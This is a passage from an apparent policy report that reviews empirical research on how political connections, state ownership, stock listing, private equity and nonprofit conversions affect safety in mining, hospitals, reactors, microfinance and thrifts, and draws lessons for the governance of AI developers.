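A company can have political protection without being state-owned. Fisman and Wang (2015), in *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections*, studied listed Chinese companies in dangerous industries, such as mining, chemicals and construction, from 2008 to 2013. They classed a company as connected if one of its top executives had been a mayor, vice-mayor or more senior official.

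Connected companies had 0.084 deaths per 1,000 employees a year, compared with 0.024 at other companies. After adjusting for size, industry and other differences, Fisman and Wang estimated that the death rate was two to three times as high at connected companies. Accidents that killed at least three people were also more than three times as common at those companies.

The pattern persisted when Fisman and Wang compared the same company in years with and without a connected executive, which suggests that it doesn't arise simply because connected companies do more dangerous work. It also persisted when they controlled for state ownership, so their finding is about political ties rather than share ownership.

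Connected companies seem to have escaped scrutiny until someone died. Fisman and Wang found no press reports of major safety violations at connected companies in years without deaths, but found them in 4.6% of cases at comparable unconnected companies. In years with deaths, the figure was about 16% for both groups. There were few such reports, and the difference in years without deaths could be due to chance.

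Some provinces then adopted "no safety, no promotion" rules, under which local officials could win promotion only if their area met its safety target. In provinces that adopted the rules during the study, the death rate fell by 86% at connected companies and by 30% at others. Provinces did not adopt the rules at random, and deaths were falling across the country anyway. Still, the much larger fall at connected companies is what one would expect if officials had been protecting them. Where the rules were in force, connected companies also received fewer pollution fines than others, and Fisman and Wang suspect that these companies had started using their influence to avoid environmental regulations instead.

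A privately owned AI developer might get similar treatment if its executives include former officials or if a government considers it vital to national security. This could happen only where safety rules exist and officials can choose not to enforce them.

### Where state-owned companies do better

Other research has linked state ownership to better conduct. *Leviathan Inc. and Corporate Environmental Engagement* (Hsu, Liang and Matos, 2021) compared 3,902 listed companies in 44 countries from 2004 to 2017. A company generally counted as state-owned if a government ultimately controlled at least 25% of its votes. On an environmental scale from 0 to 100, state-owned companies averaged 59.3 and the others 53.0. Adjusting for country, industry, size and other differences reduced the gap to 3.3 points.

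The scores rely partly on what companies publish about themselves and reward commitments as well as results, so they measure precautions and openness more than harm. But state-owned companies also emitted less carbon dioxide relative to their assets, which is harder to fake, although emissions figures were available for fewer than half of the observations.

To test whether ownership was the cause, Hsu and colleagues looked at how companies reacted to the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident. Over the next three years, state-owned companies around the world improved their environmental scores by about three points more than other companies, and the difference was greater among utilities. Comparing changes, as a difference-in-differences study does, gives stronger evidence than the simple gap in scores.

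The type of state owner also mattered. The advantage was larger when a company's own national government held the shares directly, and Hsu and colleagues found none when the shares belonged to a foreign government or a sovereign wealth fund, which invests a state's savings and tends to care more about returns. So there is little reason to expect an AI developer to become more careful because a sovereign wealth fund has bought a stake. Within China, according to *Government's green grip*, companies controlled by the most central and most local levels of government both had weaker environmental records than those controlled by the levels in between.

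The American and international results may differ partly because Konisky and Teodoro counted broken rules, while Hsu and colleagues used scores that also reward voluntary efforts. The strength of regulation may also matter, since Hsu and colleagues found that state ownership made more difference in countries with weak environmental rules. A government that wants cleaner air can tell the companies it owns to pollute less even if the law doesn't require it. Under strict rules, private companies have to meet the standard anyway, and public bodies may be better able to get away with missing it. Neither study tested this explanation directly.

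If the same is true of AI, a government could use ownership to make a developer safer while the law is weak, but its regulators might later struggle to enforce strict rules against that developer. Ownership would also make the developer safer only if the government wanted safety more than speed or prestige. Hsu and colleagues found that state-owned companies did more for the environment after their country's government moved to the left. A state-owned AI developer could likewise become more or less careful after an election, without any change in ownership.

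## Do investor pressure and a stock listing make operators less safe?

Investors fund most leading AI developers, so it matters whether some kinds of investor make an operator less careful than others. Stein's theory of short-termism predicts that managers who worry about their share price will skimp on safety measures that investors cannot see. Evidence from American coal mines fits this prediction. Mines had more deaths after they became owned by listed companies, and inspectors found more hazards of the kind that rarely cause an accident.

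The evidence from other industries is more mixed. Workers had fewer injuries after private equity firms bought their listed employers, but nursing home patients were more likely to die if a private equity firm owned the home. Nuclear reactors were apparently no less safe after utilities sold them to companies exposed to market prices.

### Coal mines under listed ownership

*Is Public Equity Deadly?* (Gilje and Wittry, 2021) covers 4,257 American coal mines between 1985 and 2018. The mines belonged to 1,411 parent companies, of which only 68 were ever listed. Coal mining suits such a study because federal inspectors must visit every underground mine at least four times a year and every surface mine at least twice, whoever owns it. For each violation, the inspector records how likely it is to cause an accident.

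Gilje and Wittry compared each mine's record before and after its listing status changed with the records of mines whose status stayed the same, much as in a difference-in-differences study. A mine came under listed ownership when a listed company bought it or when its parent first sold shares to the public. Following the same mine rules out explanations such as the type of coal or whether the mine is underground.

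| Outcome | Estimated change under listed ownership | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All safety violations | +26% | −9% to +76% |
| Low-probability violations | +57% | +11% to +121% |
| Medium-probability violations | +20% | −15% to +68% |
| High-probability violations | −2% | −29% to +36% |
| Deaths per mine per year | +0.097 | +0.02 to +0.18 |
| Coal produced per hour worked | +13% | +1% to +27% |

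*Intervals calculated from the standard errors, with violations from 1993 onwards.*

Violations clearly increased only among those that inspectors thought unlikely to cause an accident. These violations are the nearest measure in the data of tail risk, the risk of rare but severe accidents, especially since the gap between listed and private owners was widest for violations whose likely outcome was most severe. Gilje and Wittry conclude that listed companies took calculated risks rather than reckless ones, and that these risks occasionally led to deaths.

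An extra 0.097 deaths a year means about one more death per mine every ten years. Gilje and Wittry describe this as a 440% increase, because the average mine in the sample had only 0.022 deaths a year. That percentage is doubtful, since listed mines averaged only 0.044 deaths a year, less than half of the estimated increase. The mines that changed status may have been unusually large or dangerous, or a few bad years may have influenced the estimate. When Gilje and Wittry counted only accidents that killed a single miner, the estimate fell to 0.059 but was still unlikely to be due to chance, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size.

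The result also depends on following the same mines over time. Dividing average deaths by average workforce gives about 0.32 deaths per 1,000 workers a year at listed mines and 0.42 at private ones, so a simple comparison would have made the listed mines look safer.

Gilje and Wittry acknowledge that they found a correlation and cannot prove that listing caused the change, because companies choose which mines to buy and when to list. But neither safety nor productivity at the mines showed an unusual trend in the two years before a change in status, which makes it less likely that listed companies were buying mines that were already getting worse. When they revised the working paper in June 2022, they kept the main finding but no longer wrote that safety deteriorates "dramatically".

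Their data also leave out the worst recent accident in the industry, the 2010 explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine, which killed 29 people. The regulator had recorded the mine as a joint venture, and the study excluded joint ventures.

### Why would a company accept the extra risk?

Violations rose mainly at mines whose productivity grew the most over their lifetime. At those mines, low-probability violations increased by 136% under listed ownership. At the rest, they increased by 9%, which could easily be chance. This suggests that the companies were trading safety for output, and Gilje and Wittry made a rough estimate of what each side of the trade was worth to an average mine in a year:

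extra coal = 710,268 tons × 13.2% × $34 a ton = $3.19 million

extra deaths = 0.097 × $31.57 million = $3.06 million

The $31.57 million is the average fall in a listed company's market value after a fatal accident, based on 215 accidents. The calculation is crude, partly because it treats all the revenue from the extra coal as profit. It also leaves out any losses to miners and their families beyond what the company has to pay, so a company could roughly break even on a risk that was clearly harmful overall.

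The timing fits the idea that investor pressure was responsible. Where coal prices had fallen since the previous year, low-probability violations were 114% higher under listed ownership and output per hour was 14% higher. Where prices had risen, neither difference was statistically clear. Gilje and Wittry argue that shareholders struggle to tell whether profits fell because of the market or because of bad management, so a manager who fears dismissal has a reason to push for more output. The owner of a private mine is more likely to know why profits fell, which gives the manager less reason to do this.

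If AI developers behave similarly, a listing such as Anthropic's would be most dangerous when results are disappointing and shareholders cannot tell why. A developer's conduct in good years would then be weak evidence of how it would act in bad ones.

### Local owners and distant inspectors

Some of the difference may come from the strengths of private owners rather than the failings of listed ones. Gilje and Wittry found that low-probability violations rose by 130% under listed ownership at mines within 105 miles of the parent company's headquarters. At mines further away they rose by about 30%, though the evidence for that increase was weak. Productivity increased only at the nearby mines.

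They interpret this to mean that private owners take more care when they live near the miners and have a reputation to keep in the town, unlike shareholders scattered across the country. Among private owners, sole proprietors and partnerships also seemed to take fewer risks than corporations, and had lower productivity. The evidence doesn't directly measure how owners felt about their workers, and companies choose where to put their headquarters. But it is consistent with the theory that a controller who gives more weight to other people's losses will spend more on precautions.

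This restraint may not carry over well to AI. A mine owner can meet the people a roof collapse would kill, but an AI developer's products could harm strangers anywhere in the world. A founder might still care about those strangers, but not because the founder lives near headquarters.

Gilje and Wittry also tested whether distance from the regulator mattered. The mine safety agency sometimes closes or moves inspection offices, mostly to reduce travelling time across a district, so these changes should have little to do with the safety of any one mine. When a change put the inspector at least 60 miles further away, low- and medium-probability violations each rose by about 54% and output per hour rose by about 16% at listed mines relative to private ones.

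Few mines changed offices, and the increase in violations at listed mines was smaller than 54%, because part of the gap came from an apparent fall at private mines. Still, listed owners apparently took advantage of a more distant inspector, while private owners did not clearly do so, which would make supervision more valuable at listed companies.

### Are listed companies more dangerous in other industries?

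Research covering more industries suggests the opposite. *Does Sunlight Kill Germs?* (Liang, Qi and colleagues, 2022) found fewer injuries at listed American companies than at comparable private ones. In its unadjusted figures, listed companies had about 8% fewer injuries per hour worked, and about 6% fewer injuries that kept people away from work or from their normal duties.

Liang and colleagues attribute this to scrutiny. Journalists paid more attention to safety problems at listed companies, and regulators made more unscheduled inspections there and imposed larger penalties. When local newspapers closed, injuries rose more at listed companies than at private ones, which suggests that press coverage had been keeping injuries down. In *Building a safer future?*, an article about the research, Qi accepts that the stock market can also make managers short-sighted, but thinks that outside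 attention can counteract this.

The main weakness is that companies that list may differ from those that stay private in ways the researchers could not fully adjust for. The finding does not necessarily contradict the one from coal mines. Gilje and Wittry found no clear change in ordinary injuries after mines came under listed ownership, and their best estimate was a decrease. Scrutiny may work well against frequent injuries, which reporters and regulators can count. It may work less well against the risk of rare disasters, because journalists can write about an accident more easily than about a precaution that a company has quietly dropped.

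The law also requires regular inspections at private coal mines. In industries where inspectors have more choice about where to go, they may visit listed companies more often than similar private ones.

### What happens after a private equity buyout?

Private equity firms use investors' money, and usually a lot of debt, to buy whole companies that they hope to sell later at a profit. When they buy a listed company, its shares stop trading. If the stock market makes managers neglect safety, such a buyout might make the company safer.

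Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2021), in *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety*, found that workplaces became safer after private equity buyouts of listed American companies. They studied buyouts between 1997 and 2007, and matched 244 of the companies to 13,452 workplaces in a government survey of injuries. They compared changes at these workplaces with changes at others of similar size in the same industry. From the four years before a buyout to the four years after, annual injuries per 100 workers fell by 0.74 to 1.00 relative to the comparison group, or 11% to 15% of the earlier rate. The improvement appeared in the second year after the buyout and lasted at least until the fourth.

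Employers record these injuries themselves, but the drop after buyouts doesn't seem to be just underreporting by new owners, because government inspectors who arrived unannounced also found fewer violations. The new owners also don't seem to have just eliminated the most dangerous jobs, because they cut staff mainly at workplaces that already had few injuries.

Executives whom Cohn and colleagues interviewed attributed the fall in injuries to closer monitoring and a renewed focus on the core business. The new owners seem to have gained too, because companies where injuries fell further were more likely to return to the stock market, typically the most profitable way for a private equity firm to sell.

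Injuries also fell more at companies that had shown signs of short-term pressure before the buyout, such as close attention from stock analysts or large shareholders who traded often. This fits Stein's theory, but Cohn and colleagues call these conclusions speculative because those companies may have differed in other ways. The study's main weakness is that private equity firms choose their targets and may pick companies that were about to improve anyway. It also measures common injuries, such as sprains and cuts, so it provides little evidence about disasters.

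In nursing homes, private equity had the opposite effect. *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2021) used the records of individual patients in Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for older Americans. Homes owned by private equity firms took in lower-risk patients, so a simple comparison of death rates would have made these homes look safer than they were.

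To correct for this, Gupta and colleagues used an instrumental variable, which is something that influences which home a patient enters but does not otherwise affect survival. One possible instrument is the distance from a patient's house to the nearest home of each type. They found that private equity ownership raised mortality by 11%, so that 100 deaths would become 111. Nurse staffing, compliance with care standards and measures of patients' well-being all declined, which helps explain the increase.

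The estimate depends on the assumption that the instrument affects survival only through the patient's choice of home. It also applies only to patients whose choice the instrument influenced, and Gupta and colleagues describe the harm as falling on a subset of patients. The *Review of Financial Studies* published the final version of the study in 2024.

### Nuclear reactors in competitive markets

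American states began opening their electricity markets to competition in the late 1990s, and utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to independent producers. Regulators had set the utilities' prices to cover their costs, while the new owners sold power at market prices. Since most of the utilities already had private shareholders, the sales mainly changed how the reactors made money.

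*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared nuclear reactors that utilities sold with those they kept, and found that safety improved after the sales, although some policymakers had feared that the buyers would cut corners. In an article for the London School of Economics, Hausman reports relative falls in fires, serious enforcement actions, workers' exposure to radiation and unplanned power changes that signal a malfunction. She calls the estimates "noisy" because such events are rare, so they cannot establish how large the improvement was.

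A replication made the improvement look less certain. *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* (Lei and Tsai, 2019) re-examined unplanned emergency shutdowns, a main measure of reactor safety. After correcting what they considered problems with the data and methods, Lei and Tsai found much smaller and less statistically significant effects, and no significant effect when they left out 2008 and 2009. *Comment* (Hausman, 2019) responded to their criticisms in the same journal. Neither side found that the sales had made reactors less safe, but it is doubtful that the sales made reactors safer.

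Even an unchanged safety record would be notable, because the reactors also ran more after the sales. Hausman cites an increase in output of more than 40 billion kilowatt-hours a year. She suggests that the same incentive explains both results. A reactor is expensive to build but cheap to run, so an owner who sells at market prices loses a lot of profit whenever it stops, and good maintenance prevents many stoppages.

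Experience is another possible explanation. Davis and Wolfram point out in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* that most companies once owned only one or two reactors, but after deregulation the three largest came to control more than a third of US nuclear capacity. Companies with many reactors may have been better at running them, regardless of how they earned their money.

Hausman also warns that researchers cannot directly measure the risk of a catastrophe, and have to assume that it rises and falls with the smaller failures they can count. Emergency shutdowns are hard to hide, but some other counts depend on how candid managers are. In a study of French reactors, Bizet (2017) found that local monitoring made managers comply better with reporting guidelines but did not make them take more care over safety.

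### Why do the results differ?

The results are easier to reconcile if one considers who suffers from an accident and how quickly it costs the owner money.

| Setting | Safety after the change | Who bears most of the harm | Cost to the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal mines that came under listed ownership | Worse for rare accidents | Miners | Large after a death, but most violations never lead to one |
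| Listed companies bought by private equity | Better for ordinary injuries | Staff | Frequent, through injuries and fines |
| Nursing homes owned by private equity | Worse | Patients | Probably small, because poor care is hard to prove |
| Reactors sold to independent producers | No worse, perhaps better | The owner in a breakdown, the public in a disaster | Immediate, through lost output |

Private equity owners have strong reasons to save money in both factories and nursing homes, but cuts that endanger people are easier to notice in a factory. An injured worker can usually identify the machine responsible, but when a frail patient dies in a home with too few nurses, the family may never know whether another nurse would have helped. Restaurants also fit this pattern. Cohn and colleagues cite Bernstein and Sheen (2016), who found that restaurants' health ratings improved after private equity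 firms bought the parent company. Inspectors check kitchens and record what they find, so a dirty kitchen is a problem for its owner even if no customer can prove that it made them ill.

The reactor results depend on owners losing money during a shutdown and on a regulator that can order one. Hausman warns that her findings might not hold under a weaker regulator or at a plant close to retirement, where the owner has little future profit to protect and may skip repairs.

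This explanation was devised after the results were known, and with so few industries, others might fit just as well. The best support comes from the mines, where Gilje and Wittry could vary one condition at a time within a single industry. Their test of inspectors' distance is especially useful because the mines did not choose when an inspection office moved.

By the same reasoning, the reactor results would be a good guide to AI only if a regulator could both detect a dangerous capability that customers had not noticed and take the model offline at the developer's expense.

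### Debt, cash and earnings targets

Funding can affect safety even if ownership stays the same. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, found that injury rates at listed companies increase with debt. Buyouts usually add a lot of debt, which makes the fall in injuries after buyouts more surprising, as Cohn and colleagues note in the later buyout study. Injuries fell less where the buyer had borrowed more, although that estimate is imprecise. Better management may have outweighed the effect of the debt.

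Comparing companies with different debts can mislead, because a struggling company may both borrow more and have older, more dangerous equipment. Charles, Johnson and colleagues partly avoid this problem by studying mines, which had lower injury rates after shocks that increased their cash flow without otherwise changing their incentives. But more money does not always make a mine safer. When production is more valuable, a mine gives up more by spending time on safety, and they found that this effect generally outweighed the benefit of extra cash.

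Earnings targets may also affect safety. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety*, found higher injury rates at companies that just met or narrowly beat analysts' profit forecasts than at those that missed them or beat them comfortably. A company on course to fall slightly short can close the gap by working its staff harder or spending less on safety. The finding is a correlation, and companies that narrowly hit their targets may differ in other ways that affect injuries. But listing alone can't easily explain it, because analysts followed all of the companies.

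Two AI developers with the same legal form could face very different pressure if one has large debts or a target to meet next month.

### Making investors look at safety records

If managers neglect safety because investors cannot see it, publishing safety records where investors will notice them might help. The Dodd-Frank Act, an American financial reform law of 2010, made it possible to test this by requiring mine owners that file reports with the US securities regulator to include their mines' safety records. Christensen and co-authors (2017) studied the effects in *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports*. According to Gilje and Wittry's summary of the results, safety improved at the mines these companies owned, and labour productivity fell.

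The improvement probably came about because managers cared more about the records once these appeared alongside the profits. New information is a less likely explanation, because the mine safety agency already made such records public.

One weakness is that the law passed in the same year as the Upper Big Branch disaster. *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, reports that in the second year after a mining disaster, accident rates at other mines in the same state fell by 18% to 80% and productivity fell by 11%. Comparing mines affected by the disclosure rule with other mines removes any effect the disaster had on all of them equally, but not any extra pressure it may have put on the companies covered by the rule.

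Safety gained this way can be expensive. The same working paper puts the cost of the lost output at about 2.5 times the value of the accidents avoided. *Workplace Safety and Worker Productivity* reports that after regulators cited mines for "flagrant" violations, injuries fell by 20% and productivity by 6%. The lost output cost 1.3 times what the mines saved from fewer injuries. These figures depend on how one values a life or an injury, and a precaution against a much larger disaster could be worth far more. But the figures help explain why managers under pressure to produce would resist such precautions.

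Gilje and Wittry think that listed companies still take more safety risk than private ones, despite having to disclose more. A similar disclosure rule for AI developers would also give investors less comparable information. Federal inspectors record violations at every coal mine in the same categories, so investors can compare companies. AI developers largely choose what to test and how to describe the results, so a developer that tested less could look safer in its financial report.

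## What changes when a nonprofit becomes a for-profit?

When a utility sells a reactor or a listed company buys a mine, one profit-seeking owner usually replaces another. Hospitals, small lenders and savings banks test more directly whether shareholders make an organisation less careful, because hundreds of them started without shareholders and later acquired some. OpenAI has moved in the same direction, most recently in its 2025 restructuring, although a charity still controls it.

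The results vary by industry. Elderly patients were more likely to die after American hospitals became for-profit in the 1980s and 1990s, but a study of later conversions found no such increase. Microfinance lenders made larger loans at lower interest rates after they converted. Most of the research on American savings banks found that they took more risk after converting.

### What a conversion can and cannot show

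Simple comparisons between for-profit and nonprofit hospitals can mislead, because a for-profit company may prefer a rich suburb to a poor city centre, or buy hospitals that are already doing badly. *Hospital Ownership Conversions* (Sloan, 2002) reviews a study by McClellan and Staiger in which for-profit hospitals had higher death rates among heart patients. The gap shrank by about half when they compared hospitals in the same county.

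A conversion avoids this problem because the hospital stays where it is. But hospitals choose when to convert, and most do so because they are in financial trouble. In sixteen case studies that Sloan cites, all but one hospital gave current or expected financial stress as a reason. A hospital that was running out of money might have got worse under its old owner too. Or it might have closed, in which case patients could be better off after the conversion even if care got worse.

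Researchers can partly deal with this by checking whether a hospital's record was already getting worse before it converted, and by studying hospitals that gave up for-profit status. If the upheaval of a new owner causes the harm to patients, deaths should rise after conversions in both directions.

### Did more patients die after hospitals converted?

Picone, Chou and Sloan (2002), in *Are for-profit hospital conversions harmful to patients and to Medicare?*, made both checks. They used records of Medicare patients aged 65 and over who entered hospital between 1984 and 1995. Of the 3,645 hospitals in their sample, 133 changed from government or nonprofit ownership to for-profit, and 81 changed the other way. They adjusted for factors including each patient's age, diagnoses, income and ability to manage daily tasks.

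| Time of admission | Hospitals that became for-profit | Hospitals that stopped being for-profit |
|---|---|---|
| 3–4 years before conversion | −0.1 | −10.8 |
| 1–2 years before | −1.9 | +1.2 |
| Year of conversion | −0.1 | −4.9 |
| 1–2 years after | +9.2 | −7.4 |
| 3 or more years after | +0.1 | −11.2 |

*Change in the chance of dying within a year of admission, in percentage points, compared with admissions at least five years before conversion.*

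Deaths increased at hospitals only after they became for-profit, so the rise does not seem to continue an earlier decline in care. Deaths did not rise at hospitals that gave up for-profit status. They were 11 points lower in the long run, but they had been almost as low three or four years before the conversion, so the change in ownership probably did not cause the drop.

In the baseline period, about a quarter of patients at the hospitals that became for-profit died within a year, so nine more deaths per hundred is a very large increase. The estimate is imprecise because it depends on only about 200 admissions, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 17 points. It is also uncertain whether the harm was temporary. When Picone and colleagues adjusted for the area instead of for each hospital, the death rate was still 5 points higher three or more years after conversion.

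Staff cuts are a plausible cause. Employment reached its lowest point one or two years after hospitals became for-profit. Wage spending fell even more sharply in the year of conversion, which suggests the hospitals lost many of their more skilled employees. Employment and wage spending then partly recovered, around the time deaths declined. Picone and colleagues suggest the new managers cut too far in pursuit of profit, noticed the results and relented. Operating margins still ended up 6 points higher than they had been five or more years before conversion.

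Picone and colleagues also emphasise that the increase was clearest in deaths within a year, which outsiders cannot easily trace to a hospital. That would fit Hart and colleagues' theory that private owners cut aspects of quality that a contract cannot specify. But deaths within 30 days also rose by 3 points, and because far fewer patients die that soon, the proportional increase was about as large, although it could have been chance. So the pattern is only weak evidence that hospitals protected the patients whose deaths people would notice.

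A study of more recent conversions found no harm. Karen Joynt, John Orav and Ashish Jha (2014) compared 237 hospitals that became for-profit between 2003 and 2010 with 631 that did not, looking at the two years before and after each conversion (Becker's Hospital Review, *Hospital for-profit conversion doesn’t mean lower quality, study finds*). Mortality among Medicare patients rose by 0.1% at the converted hospitals and 0.2% at the others, a difference that could easily be chance (HealthDay). Profit margins improved by 2.2% at the converted hospitals and 0.4% at the others (The Incidental Economist, *What happens when hospitals flip to for-profit status?*). Jha concluded that anyone trying to improve hospital care should regard for-profit or nonprofit status as "a distraction" (Harvard, *Hospitals converting to for profit status show better financial health*, 2014).

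### Why do the hospital results differ?

The length of follow-up cannot explain the disagreement, because Joynt and colleagues examined the same two years after conversion in which Picone and colleagues found the most deaths. The date of the conversions might explain it. Joynt and colleagues point out that the conversions of the 1990s came before national programmes to monitor hospital quality and before powerful consumer groups took an interest in safety. If that is the reason, hospitals resemble the restaurants that became cleaner under private equity, where inspectors could see the results of any cuts. But this explanation is untested, and because the earlier estimate depends on so few admissions, part of the increase in deaths may have been due to chance.

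Findings also depend on which outcome is measured. Using hospital records from 1988 to 1996, Sloan found that in-hospital deaths did not change after hospitals became for-profit, but more patients developed pneumonia as a complication. His records ended at discharge, so they could not include the later deaths he had found with Picone and Chou.

Evidence on care for the poor is also inconsistent. Thorpe and colleagues, whose study Sloan reviews, found that unpaid care fell from 5.3% to 4.7% of revenue when nonprofit hospitals became for-profit, and from 5.2% to 2.7% when public hospitals did. Sloan's own data showed no change in how readily converted hospitals admitted patients who were uninsured or on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. Both findings could be true if hospitals cut unpaid care mainly for patients who did not stay overnight, whom Sloan's data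 left out. Joynt and colleagues also found no change in the proportion of poor patients, but as The Incidental Economist notes, they had no reliable measure of charity care.

Comparing converted hospitals with their neighbours may also hide part of the effect, because conversion can change the neighbours too. Medicare pays more for some diagnoses than for others, which gives hospitals a reason to record the expensive ones. Sloan describes research by Silverman and Skinner which found that the share of patients with pneumonia and similar infections assigned to the most expensive category rose by 10 percentage points at hospitals that stayed nonprofit and by 37 points at those that became for-profit. But nonprofits were much more likely to inflate diagnoses if they faced more competition from for-profit hospitals. Mission-controlled AI developers might likewise come to resemble their investor-owned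 competitors, and comparing the two would then show little difference even if ownership mattered a great deal.

### Larger loans and the measurement of mission drift

Microfinance lenders make small loans to people whom ordinary banks turn away. Charities and other non-governmental organisations started most of these lenders, but more than 200 have become banks since the Bolivian lender PRODEM did so in 1992.

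*From NGOs to banks* (D'Espallier, Goedecke and colleagues, 2016) studied 66 lenders that became shareholder-owned, using data from 1993 to 2011. It compared what happened after each conversion with what the lender's earlier record predicted would have happened without it. Interest rates fell from 39.5% to 33.6% on average, and the paper attributes 3.9 percentage points of that fall to the conversion. Operating costs fell by about nine points relative to the lenders' size, but they had already been falling for years, and the conversion accounts for only 1.1 points.

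The average loan rose from $566 before conversion to $1,368 after. D'Espallier and colleagues note in their 2017 published version that people often take larger loans as a sign of mission drift, because poor people usually borrow small amounts. Unlike the figures for interest and costs, this comparison of loan sizes does not subtract any existing trend. Still, loans had grown only modestly before conversion, then jumped in the year of conversion and the year after.

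The average alone cannot reveal whether a lender has abandoned the poor. Suppose a lender has 100 poor clients who borrow $500 each. The average loan would double to $1,000 in any of these cases:

| What the lender does | Poor clients afterwards | Poor clients as a share of all clients |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces half of them with richer clients who borrow $1,500 each | 50 | 50% |
| Keeps them all and adds 100 richer clients who borrow $1,500 each | 100 | 50% |
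| Keeps them all and lends each of them $1,000 | 100 | 100% |

Roy Mersland, one of the researchers, told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that larger loans could mean that a lender has moved towards richer customers, but could also mean that better funding lets it offer its existing customers loans that suit them better. Only in the first case does the lender serve fewer poor people. Lenders did have more money to lend after conversion, because they borrowed more on commercial terms and took deposits from many more savers.

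Lower interest rates don't show that a lender has kept its poorest clients. A large loan costs less to administer per dollar than a small one, so a lender that replaced those clients with richer ones could also charge less. Other researchers have used the proportion of clients who are women, and D'Espallier and colleagues cite two studies in which it fell after conversion. But that proportion can fall while the number of women rises, just as the second lender in the example halves its proportion of poor clients without losing any. The best evidence would come from following individual clients to see who could still borrow. Mersland says that banks often have to turn away people who lack documents such as tax cards or marriage certificates, which suggests that some of the original clients can no longer borrow.

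Judging an AI developer by the proportion of its staff who work on safety would raise the same problem. That proportion could fall because the developer dismissed safety researchers, or because it hired more of them but expanded its sales staff faster.

D'Espallier and colleagues did not compare the converted lenders with lenders that stayed nonprofit, because they thought the two groups would differ too much. Their estimates therefore depend on how well they predicted each lender's future from its past. Conversion also brought all but five of the 66 lenders under bank regulation. Some regulators cap interest rates or require clearer prices, so regulation may explain more of the fall in interest rates than shareholders do.

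### Did savings banks take more risk?

American savings banks and savings and loan associations, together known as thrifts, mostly lend to people buying homes. Many are mutuals, which belong to their depositors. A mutual has no outside shareholders and its depositors rarely vote, though it is not a charity. Many mutuals became stock companies during the 1980s.

Shareholders have more to gain from risky lending than depositors do. Suppose a thrift has $4 million of its own capital and can make loans that are equally likely to gain $10 million or lose $14 million. Shareholders would gain $10 million or lose their $4 million, for an average gain of $3 million. The other $10 million of any loss would fall on depositors or, if the government insures deposits, on the public. Their average loss would be $5 million, so the loans would lose money overall. Shavell described the same problem in companies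 too poor to pay for the accidents they cause. Insured depositors would have little reason to object to such loans, but the managers of a mutual own no shares and would lose their jobs if it failed.

Esty (1997), in *Organizational form and risk taking in the savings and loan industry*, found that thrifts put more money into risky assets and had more variable profits after they converted from mutual to stock ownership. In *A case study of organizational form and risk shifting*, he compared two thrifts that had been similar before 1983. One became a stock company and only then adopted a riskier strategy. It paid large sums to its controlling shareholders before it eventually failed.

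Katerina Simons, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, found in 1992 that converted savings banks in New England had also lost more money. In 1990, after the region's property boom had collapsed, those that had converted in 1986 and 1987 wrote off 2.1% of their loans on average, compared with 0.8% at mutuals. But the banks that converted had favoured risky loans even before they did so. Construction loans, among the riskiest, rose from 2.9% to 7.3% of their assets between 1985 and 1988, and from 1.9% to 4.5% at mutuals. A difference-in-differences calculation gives

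(7.3 − 2.9) − (4.5 − 1.9) = 1.8 percentage points

About a third of the 2.8-point gap in 1988 already existed before the conversions. Ownership may not explain all of the rest either, since banks that wanted to take more risk may have converted to raise the money for it.

Managers also had a personal reason to convert. They and their fellow directors typically bought about 20% of the new shares, below market value. Among 55 New England thrifts that converted in 1986, shares had risen an average of 62% by March 1987. Mutual thrifts therefore had the same weakness that Glaeser and Shleifer saw in nonprofits whose founders can convert and cash out. However, Simons found no sign that the managers foresaw the crash. During 1987 they were more likely to buy more shares than to sell.

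Schrand and Unal (1998), in *Hedging and Coordinated Risk Management*, studied 81 thrifts that converted between 1984 and 1988. The thrifts quickly reduced their risk from changes in interest rates but gradually took on more risk that borrowers would not repay. Someone who measured only interest-rate risk would have concluded that conversion made the thrifts more careful. An AI developer could similarly strengthen its protection against hackers, who threaten its own business, while testing its models less thoroughly for dangers to the public.

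The effect of ownership also depended on who bore the losses when a thrift failed. Until 1989, a government agency often rescued failing thrifts. Its replacement could at first only sell or close them, so shareholders stood to lose everything. In *Government Assistance and Moral Hazard* (2022), Sharma found that stock thrifts then moved more of their money into safe assets, while mutuals, which had taken less risk before, changed little. This suggests that a government could make investor-owned AI developers more careful by convincing them that it would not rescue them after a disaster.

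Jahera (2006), however, found no significant financial changes after thrifts converted. Mutuals did prove safer again in the next housing crash. *Organizational Form and Thrift Risk During the US Housing Boom and Bust* (Balla, Prescott and Rosenberger, 2025) found that 2.3% of smaller mutual thrifts failed between 2007 and 2013, compared with 11.5% of stock thrifts. Mutuals were still less likely to fail after adjusting for their loans, capital and local economy, but the study compared different thrifts, not the same thrifts before and after conversion.

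### How quickly did things change?

In all three industries, organisations converted largely to get money or to compete, and other things changed besides ownership. Many hospitals joined a chain, and the case studies in Sloan's review found that this affected their decisions more than the type of owner did. Microfinance lenders came under a regulator, and thrifts had recently gained the freedom to make risky loans. None of these studies can fully separate the effect of having shareholders from the effects of these other changes.

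| Organisation | By the end of the first year after conversion | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | Wage spending fell sharply | Deaths were higher over the first two years, then fell at least partway back |
| Microfinance lenders | Average loans jumped | Interest rates and operating costs continued to fall for several years |
| Savings banks | Protection against interest-rate changes increased | Loan losses rose once the property market weakened |

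Managers first changed what they directly controlled, such as wages, financial contracts and the size of loans. Harm took longer to appear. New England's savings banks had negligible loan losses during the boom, even as they made the loans that later failed. At a newly converted AI developer, cuts to safety staff or testing time would be a better early warning than accidents.

Some changes begin before the legal conversion. Mersland says that microfinance lenders normally started changing how they worked three to five years beforehand. Schrand and Unal found that thrifts whose managers would later own many shares began to reduce their interest-rate risk about a year before converting. Comparing an organisation after conversion with its final year as a nonprofit could therefore miss part of the effect, because its managers may already have been preparing for shareholders that year.

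## Does a public-benefit charter or a controlling foundation change behaviour?

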